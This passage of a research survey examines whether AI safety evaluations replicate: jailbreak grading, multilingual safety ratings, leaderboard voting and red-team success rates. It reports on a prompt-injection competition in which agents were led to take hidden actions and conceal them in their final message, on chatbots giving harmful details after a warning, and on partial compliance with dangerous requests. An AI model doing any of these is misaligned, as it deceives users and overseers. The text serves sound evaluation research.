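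OpenAI warns against exact comparisons even within its own tests. It tested Anthropic's models through a public interface and knew them less well than its own. In one test, it took conversations that human testers had designed to exploit weaknesses in particular models and replayed exactly the same messages to the others. Claude might have different weaknesses that those messages did not expose.

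Software did most of the grading, but human review changed how OpenAI interpreted an important result. OpenAI tested how well the models resisted *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The two Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader's mistakes.

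For example, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without openly breaking the law. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Claude Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and advised applying them equally to everyone. Claude models gave this kind of indirect refusal more often, so a grader that recognised only blunt refusals disadvantaged them.

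OpenAI supports its manual review with examples, but not with corrected scores or a measure of agreement between reviewers. If the staff read only answers that the grader had marked as failures, they could find harmless answers marked as harmful but would miss harmful ones marked as harmless. A second laboratory would need to re-grade a sample of both passes and failures to confirm that the gap had disappeared.

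### Government institutes share a test

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which belong to an international network that runs joint tests. In the first joint test, in late 2024, the institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the aim was to learn how to run a test together, not to produce new results. The institutes used three standard benchmarks of ability, including one of multilingual knowledge. These benchmarks have answer keys, so the exercise did not test whether human judgments of safety replicate.

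*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that did use human raters. It tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. The full set contained 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, though some languages had only part of it.

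Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote a guide for the raters. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing setups. The reruns tested whether a model behaves the same way when somebody else operates it, but not whether a second group of raters would label its answers the same way.

The raters decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. A language model also judged the answers, but the published rates use the human verdict where the two disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were rated acceptable. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which.

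Each institute rated between one and three languages, so a difference between two languages could come from the model's answers or from the raters. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. But this is the participants' own assessment, and most languages had few raters and little cross-checking. Raters sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes also discussed difficult cases and added a "not applicable" label during the work, which probably made their standards more alike but also made the panels less independent.

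The human and automatic verdicts differed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. The most common reason was that a chatbot began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the automatic judge often accepted. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The chatbot explained the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automatic judge rated this acceptable, but the human raters did not, because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. Other people could reasonably agree with the automatic judge, so the mismatch alone does not show which verdict another human panel would have given.

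The Cantonese test shows how a laboratory's location can change what counts as unsafe. The Canadian team wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was harmless. A laboratory in a country with longer copyright terms could apply the same guidelines correctly and judge the same help harmful.

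The network has since tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the two models' highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, lower than in the earlier tests of conversation. The tasks and models had changed, so the lower rates don't show that the earlier results failed to replicate. Automatic judges again often disagreed with the human raters, and the institutes concluded that the judges could not yet reliably replace people.

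A direct test of replication would take the network comparatively little work, because it already has the answers and a shared guide from the multilingual exercise. For example, French speakers in Canada and France could label the same French answers without seeing each other's labels. The institutes could then compare the two groups' labels on each answer, their acceptability rates and their ranking of the two models.

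## Do leaderboards built on human votes keep their order?

Public leaderboards often collect tens of thousands of votes or more, far more judgments than most panels of raters provide, so a large gap between two chatbots is unlikely to reverse. But the top chatbots often have nearly equal scores, so a handful of votes, a change in who is voting, or a round of private testing can decide which comes first. The order is also a poor guide to safety, because voters tend to mark a chatbot down for refusing a request.

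### From votes to a ranking

A leaderboard can't simply count wins, because a chatbot that meets weak opponents will win more often. Arena and many similar sites use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a method from 1952 that gives each chatbot a single score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of winning. If R_A and R_B are the scores of chatbots A and B:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

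The 400 comes from chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70.4 points, so A is about 141 points ahead of C. The rating model predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, although no voter has compared the two.

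Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 55 of 100 votes. No set of scores fits all three results. The best compromise places each chatbot 35 points above the next, which implies that A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time. In the actual votes, A beat B 60% of the time and C 55%. A single score per chatbot cannot record that C does unusually well against A. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot can win every head-to-head contest and still not come first in a Bradley-Terry ranking.

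The original model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss for each chatbot, and a decisive vote as two wins for the winner. Ties therefore pull the two chatbots' scores together, even when both answers were good only because the question was easy.

A chatbot rated 10 points above another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 51.4% of the votes between them, or 1.44 percentage points more than half. The 95% margin of error on a share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of votes. Reducing that margin to 1.44 percentage points takes about 4,600 direct comparisons. If the two chatbots were never compared directly and each faced only an equally strong third chatbot, they would need about 9,300 votes each.

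If the true lead is 10 points, A would come out ahead in about 97% of repeats with 4,600 new direct votes each. But its lead would exceed the margin of error in only about half of them, so one honestly run leaderboard could easily show A as "significantly" better while another does not.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the leader. There were too many combinations to try, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation is exact, so every reversal they report is real, but they may have missed smaller sets of votes that would also have changed the leader.

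They applied it to an old set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. Deleting two votes swapped the top two chatbots, both preview versions of GPT-4. In those votes, one of the two, GPT-4-0125-preview, had lost to much weaker chatbots, once on packaging Python code and once on programming projects for a student's CV. The paper is inconsistent about which version originally led, but deleting a chatbot's defeats can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second before the deletion.

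Surprising results affect a Bradley-Terry score most. If a chatbot has a predicted 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it. One eccentric or careless vote for a weak chatbot can therefore cancel several ordinary ones.

| Data | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data | Leader unchanged after deleting a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
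| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77 of 100 trials |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% | 100 of 100 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100 of 100 |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100 of 100 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100 of 100 |

Ordinary confidence intervals do not measure this weakness, because they show how much scores vary by chance, while Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging deletion possible. Arena calculates its intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the existing votes, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. Any given vote is missing from about 37% of these samples, so both of the crucial votes are missing from roughly one in seven. But those samples also omit or repeat thousands of other votes,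 in no particular direction. Bootstrapping also treats votes as independent draws from one population, which is doubtful when the same people vote repeatedly.

The researchers chose the two votes specifically to change the ranking, and the leading models were almost tied. Random deletions were less disruptive. After about 575 random votes were removed, the Chatbot Arena leader kept first place in 77% of trials, and every other leader in the study kept it in all 100. Still, the Chatbot Arena leader never had a meaningful lead, since it lost first place in nearly a quarter of trials when only 1% of the votes were removed.

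The near-tie between the top two chatbots explains much, but not all, of the result. When Huang and colleagues removed every contest involving the second-placed chatbot, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed chatbots, they had to delete 63. Under Arena's more cautious ranking, in which chatbots with overlapping intervals share a place, deleting 29 votes still changed which chatbots shared first place.

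In a large dataset, it is less alarming than it looks that removing a small percentage of votes can change a ranking. If two chatbots are compared 10,000 times and one wins 5,100 to 4,900, its lead is barely statistically significant, and deleting 200 of its votes, or 2% of the total, erases it. With a million votes, a lead of 501,000 to 499,000 is equally significant, but deleting only 0.2% of the votes erases it. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be fragile without any careless voters.

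Among the chatbot rankings, MT-bench's was the hardest to change. It used 80 carefully written questions and mostly graduate students as voters, and Huang and colleagues suggest that both helped. But it compared only six chatbots, which probably differed more in quality than Arena's leaders. When a language model replaced the human voters, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%, so expert voters cannot fully explain the ranking's stability.

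### A leaderboard with recruited voters

Arena takes votes from anyone who visits its site. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited voters for HUMAINE, a leaderboard comparing 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous chatbots at once. The participant then chose the better chatbot, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall. The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to handle ties and group differences, and weighted the groups to match the census.

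Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. A model's rank within one group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliations and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

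Part of each average must be due to chance, because each group cast only a fraction of the votes and closely matched models swap ranks easily. An analyst could estimate that part by dividing the voters into random groups of the same size and measuring how much the ranks shift between them. The groups were similar in size, so chance should affect all three averages about equally, and the larger average for age probably reflects a real difference. These results concern preferences about whole conversations, and demographic differences in safety ratings may not follow the same pattern.

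Voters in HUMAINE compared chatbots on four qualities, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety". They declared a tie on that quality in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner. A thousand comparisons therefore yield about 350 decisive votes on trust and safety, and 900 on the overall winner.

The conversations gave voters little basis for judging safety. More than 70% were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking. A conversation about a recipe, for example, will rarely show that one chatbot is safer than another. Petrova and colleagues say the models may also have been about equally safe, but they conclude that free conversation is the wrong setting for judging safety and recommend scenarios designed to test it.

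Even the decisive votes are hard to interpret, because the category covers reliability and transparency as well as safety. A voter could reasonably vote against a chatbot in this category for inventing a football score.

### How voters treat refusals

Safety evaluators usually want a chatbot to refuse a harmful request, but the person who made the request may not. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers and used it to find refusals in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons.

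| Type of answer | Wins against all answers | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Refusal for technical reasons, such as missing data | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

(Normal answers win less than half the time because many comparisons end in a tie.)

The effect on a leaderboard could be substantial. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, except that one refuses 5% of prompts and the other answers them all. Leaving ties aside, the one that refuses wins half the votes on the other 95% of prompts but only 4% of the votes on those it refuses. Its overall share is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 4% = 47.7%, which puts it 16 Elo points behind, even if every refusal was correct.

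Voters do give some weight to harm. Pasch found that refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. Some of the refusals that voters penalized may also have been overcautious, in which case the penalty was fair.

The comparison does not prove that refusing caused the losses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that Pasch made no causal adjustment, so differences between the prompts or the chatbots could account for part of the gap. To estimate the effect of refusals, Kireyev relied on cases where the same chatbot refused one prompt but answered a nearly identical one, partly by chance. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear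 effect. Leaving a conversation is different from voting against a chatbot, but these results are better evidence than Pasch's comparison that refusals themselves put some people off.

The wording of refusals matters too. In the user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance drew the least negative. A developer could therefore raise its leaderboard score either by making refusals more tactful, which is harmless, or by giving part of a dangerous answer, which might do harm.

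A leaderboard based on general preference could therefore replicate perfectly and still rank a less safe chatbot first. Even if people voted on safety and the evaluator supplied risky prompts, the voters would have to be people who don't want the harmful answers for themselves.

### Private tests and unequal access

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena contests and accused the site of favouring large developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They mainly objected that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

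Choosing the best of several scores favours luck as well as quality. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model, the highest-scoring copy would on average score about 13 points above the model's true level. New votes would tend to bring that score back down, even though the chatbot had not changed.

Singh and colleagues suggest a much larger advantage, but they are inconsistent about its size, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these numbers came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical copies, so Arena's figure is plausible if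 the advantage comes from luck alone. Real versions also differ in quality, and Arena argues that helping a developer find its best one is a legitimate use of the site.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran something close to a replication by secretly submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. The score therefore replicated within its stated error, but the copies ranked five places apart, and a reader who saw only the ranking would have thought one was better.

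Unequal access to Arena's data could cause a more lasting problem. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Fully open-source models received another 8.9%. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests, which is close to the researchers' combined total of 38.6%. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that share is fair. Arena says that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

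Developers can use the data to adapt a model to Arena's prompts, some of which recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a test built from Arena prompts, and the version whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower than the first on a general knowledge test, 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

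Arena objected that a language model had judged the comparisons and that the test was not run on the live leaderboard. Those are fair reasons for caution about the size of the effect. But the experiment shows how a model could improve on one site's prompts without improving elsewhere, and another leaderboard would probably not reproduce such a gain.

The model on a leaderboard sometimes differs from the one released to the public. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

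Arena has since tightened its rules, though it still allows private testing of several versions. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on Arena's leaderboard. If Arena collected the votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. An undated version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains the same provisions.

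These rules deal with substituted models better than with lucky scores. If the votes from private testing still count, 3,000 new votes would only halve a lucky 13-point advantage. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the advantage. The minimum of 1,000 votes is also low, since it leaves a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

### The same chatbots on another date or another site

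A leaderboard's order can change when the mix of languages its voters use changes, even if the chatbots and the voters' opinions stay the same. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Khalaf and colleagues found that language groups often prefer different models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two language groups drawn at random in proportion to their size would prefer different models 42% to 47% of the time.

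Suppose people writing in English prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 55% of votes, and everyone else prefers A in 42%. A would win 51.9% of all votes with the language mix of April 2023 but 49.3% with that of January 2025, so it would drop below B. Separate rankings by language would show that neither group's preferences had changed.

Retired models are a further difficulty because their scores depend on the prompts people wrote before the models were retired. Singh and colleagues simulated votes on four chatbots as the votes shifted gradually from one kind of task to another. Retiring one chatbot halfway through changed the final order of the others. Arena adjusts its scores for how often each pair of models meets, but no adjustment can supply a retired model's answers to new kinds of prompt. A fair comparison between two dates would require keeping the same models available throughout and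 calculating separate scores from each period's votes.

Rankings can also be compared across sites. Khalaf and colleagues analysed votes from both LMArena and HUMAINE, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in the LMArena votes, as it had been in HUMAINE's own ranking. The agreement is encouraging because LMArena relies on volunteers who write in many languages, while HUMAINE uses paid participants in two countries. Automated benchmarks can give a different result. Petrova and colleagues note that the same model ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of such benchmarks.

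A shared winner is weak evidence about the rest of the order, especially as Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear lead in HUMAINE. A fuller comparison would use only the model versions that appear on both sites, calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings, and check whether the pairs that changed places had been nearly tied. It could include a third set of voters, since Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard based on the company's own chat platform.

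## Do red-team results hold up when the test is repeated?

A second team can often confirm that a chatbot fails in a particular way by replaying the conversation that exposed the failure. Reproducing an attack success rate is much harder, because the rate depends on the attackers, how much time they have and the judge, as well as on the chatbot. In two large public competitions, the same developer's models resisted attacks best, but neither competition compared results from independent teams testing the same model.

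### Why attacking is harder to repeat than rating

A red teamer has to find a bad answer before judging it, while a rater only has to judge the answer. So two red teamers can spend a day on the same chatbot without seeing the same answer.

Red teamers also differ far more in skill and resources than raters do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. The attackers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and had from thirty minutes to two weeks.

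A few people can shape the result of a large red-team exercise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by tampering with material that the models read while working as agents. When the researchers grouped near-identical successful attacks, they found five groups that worked across several tasks and models. Four of these groups each came entirely from one person. The largest of the five contained 63 successful attacks and covered 21 of the 41 tasks. If those four people had not entered, some models might have looked safer.

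Red-team tests are even harder to repeat because developers fix the failures that a red team finds. If a second team then finds fewer failures, the chatbot may have improved or the team may be weaker. The second team may also have read about the first team's methods, which would help it find failures.

### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients in general would fare. They argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful when the rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity accurately. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails the first condition, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues think red-team studies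 often make comparisons of this kind.

An evaluator checking a comparison can start with the *goals*, the things that attackers try to make the chatbot do. One well-known study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten in each of 16 categories. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten on political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category, but answering harmless questions does not make a chatbot unsafe. A second laboratory using ten clearly harmful requests would probably get a much lower rate from the same chatbot.

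The *conditions* include the attackers' budget, their access to the system and what they know about it. Their instructions also affect the results, at least for automated attackers. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions and gave each to the same AI attacker. The attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time with versions that included worked examples and 14.4% with the others. It did worse with versions that defined the harm (15.1%) than with those that did not (18.7%). All 45 versions came from only five original texts, so some other feature of the texts could explain these differences.

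Feffer and colleagues also varied the type of harm. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. They conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the model. But an instruction that names a different harm sets a different goal, so this result mostly shows that repeated tests must share a goal, and shows less about the effect of wording. The simulations also involved no people. A human red teamer might ignore a badly written instruction, or follow it more narrowly than a machine would.

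The *success criteria* define what counts as a failure by the chatbot, and the *judge* is the person or software that applies them. A good definition doesn't guarantee a good judge, and a judge can be consistent without a proper definition. According to Feffer and colleagues, a 2022 Anthropic exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly" without giving them examples. Two participants could follow that instruction faithfully and report very different things.

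### How counting the best of many attempts changes the rate

The last thing to check is *aggregation*, the rule for combining many attempts into one number. An attack success rate is often the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. An evaluator may allow one attempt at each goal, or fifty, and count the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. All 50 fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so:

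chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ = 39.5%

Two laboratories could therefore report success rates of 1% and 39.5% for the same chatbot without either making a mistake.

A reader also cannot convert between the per-attempt and best-of-50 success rates without knowing how success varies between goals. If each of 100 goals has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the best-of-50 rate is 39.5%. If one goal succeeds every time and the other 99 never succeed, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the best-of-50 rate is only 1%. Human attempts add a further complication because they are not independent. A person may do better than a calculation that assumes independence would predict by learning from each refusal, and will do worse by repeating the same hopeless idea.

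Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that count success over many attempts for one method but on a single answer for another. One study reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the study judged only one answer from the older method. With 392 independent attempts, a method with a 1% chance of success on each would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

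Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. An earlier study had put each of the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B, an old model from Meta, once and reported a 31% success rate. When they made each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and counted the best result, the rate rose to 83%, compared with 88% for the most successful of the 17 elaborate methods in the earlier study. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but most of the elaborate method's apparent advantage could have come from the number of attempts.

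Success rates in human red-team exercises also depend on how successes are counted and how many attempts are allowed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.4%. The paper's own breakdown divides successes by user sessions, which gives an average of 12.7%. Attackers eventually achieved all 44 goals against every model, a rate of 100% if counted by goal. When the organisers later replayed a selection of the successful attacks, one attempt per goal achieved between 20% and 60% of the goals, depending on the model. Ten attempts per goal achieved nearly all of them for most models.

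### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a red team finds nothing. If a chatbot's true failure rate is p, it survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts with no failures, a failure rate of up to about 1% is still plausible.

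Medical statisticians have used this rule since the 1980s, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. The last column below gives the chance that a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 attempts would show no failures in the test.

| Attempts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
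| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

If two laboratories each ran 520 attempts on a chatbot with a true attack success rate of 0.1%, about half the time one would report no successful attacks and the other would report at least one. Both results are compatible with the same upper bound, so the difference isn't a failed replication.

The bound also assumes that the judge notices every failure. If the judge catches only two thirds of them, 300 attempts with no recorded failure give an upper bound of about 1.5% instead of 1%. And the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But the real messages came from ordinary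 use, so the test prompts might still resemble what attackers write.

Kaur argues that some critics have dismissed clean results too quickly, and calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. If a chatbot's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%. A single failure in those 520 prompts would instead raise it from 50% to 61%.

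Kaur concludes from such calculations that a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure when failures are common, and weaker when they are rare. The claim about common failures needs care, because a single failure can also be evidence of safety. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing just one is also evidence for the lower rate. In Kaur's main examples of a clean result "outweighing" a failure, both results are evidence of safety, and the clean one is only stronger. The claim about rare failures is more useful to a regulator. If the worry is a failure rate below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the chatbot has that rate rather than half that rate. Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging such tests for the rarest dangers and look for other kinds of evidence.

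In human red teaming, n should be the number of independent campaigns. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has completed only one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. Kaur would count a second trial only when somebody else starts from the beginning without knowing what the first person tried. Most exercises are small by this standard. If five such campaigns all fail, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that a sixth would succeed.

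But a single campaign can be much stronger evidence than a single prompt. If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure to break a model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list would need around 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much at the 0.1% and 0.05% rates above. If the team would also break 85% of the safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples. To estimate how often its red team breaks unsafe models, a laboratory would have to try the team on a model that it already knows to be unsafe, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

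Kaur also examined eight widely used sets of test prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, but none is large enough for this to hold at a failure rate of 0.1%. In nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents reported how much related tests tended to fail together.

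The one complete rate was still ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The company had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count against a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. A second laboratory that collected one response per prompt would have no exact figure to compare with its own.

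### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A judge who makes mistakes can create a difference between two equally safe chatbots. If the judge catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, the reported rate will on average be:

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers. Checking the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal the problem. OpenAI encountered similarly uneven errors when its automatic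 grader mistook Claude's indirect refusals for failures.

Human judges also find these decisions difficult. In its pilot, NIST asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken its rules. Of the answers it lists as non-calibrated, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". The violation rate is 29% if the undecided answers are left out, 25% if they count as safe and 40% if they count as violations. In a smaller set of calibrated answers, 49 of 267, or 18%, were "yes". The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not be the reason for the gap. These figures include ordinary use and scripted tests as well as attacks.

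Large exercises produce too many answers for people to read, so most now use a language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges against 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four chatbots under five kinds of attack. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% on whether the answer was harmful.

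The researchers then selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless by the human labels, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right only slightly more often. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which chatbot had written the answer, which can make equally safe chatbots look different. On undisguised requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

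Earlier studies had found that similar judges agreed closely with people, partly because those studies used easier material. If a test contains 900 plain refusals and 100 confusing answers, a judge that gets every refusal right and 57% of the confusing answers right will score 95.7% overall. Attacks can also produce garbled or evasive text unlike anything in the earlier tests, and a judge that works well on one chatbot's style may misread another's. Topic matters too, since subtle propaganda is harder to judge than open violence.

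The researchers' choice of answers to label also made the new test unusually hard. To save money, they ran a fifth automatic judge over all the answers and asked people to label only those it flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. (One passage of the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) The sample therefore left out almost all the obvious refusals and consisted mainly of answers that the fifth judge had wrongly flagged. Other judges trained on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes. The "coin flip" therefore describes the judges' accuracy on flagged answers, and their accuracy on all the answers in a red-team exercise would be much higher.

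Success rates depend on the suspicious answers, though, especially when attackers have many attempts. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000, it will almost certainly record at least one success in 10,000 attempts, even if the chatbot never fails. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful, and the lowest afterwards. The correction removes false alarms, but the corrected rates could be too low because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed, so any failures it missed remain uncounted.

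Using several automated judges does not solve the problem, because on some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. The researchers could raise average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, but a test limited to harms that software detects easily would miss others.

Some exercises avoid much of this difficulty by choosing goals that a computer can check. In the competition with 464 entrants, most tasks required the agent to take a specific action, such as marking an important email as read, and a program checked whether it had. For most tasks, a language model also had to decide whether the agent's final message concealed the action, which brings back some room for error. The organisers had not tested the pass mark on this competition's data.

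### What public competitions show

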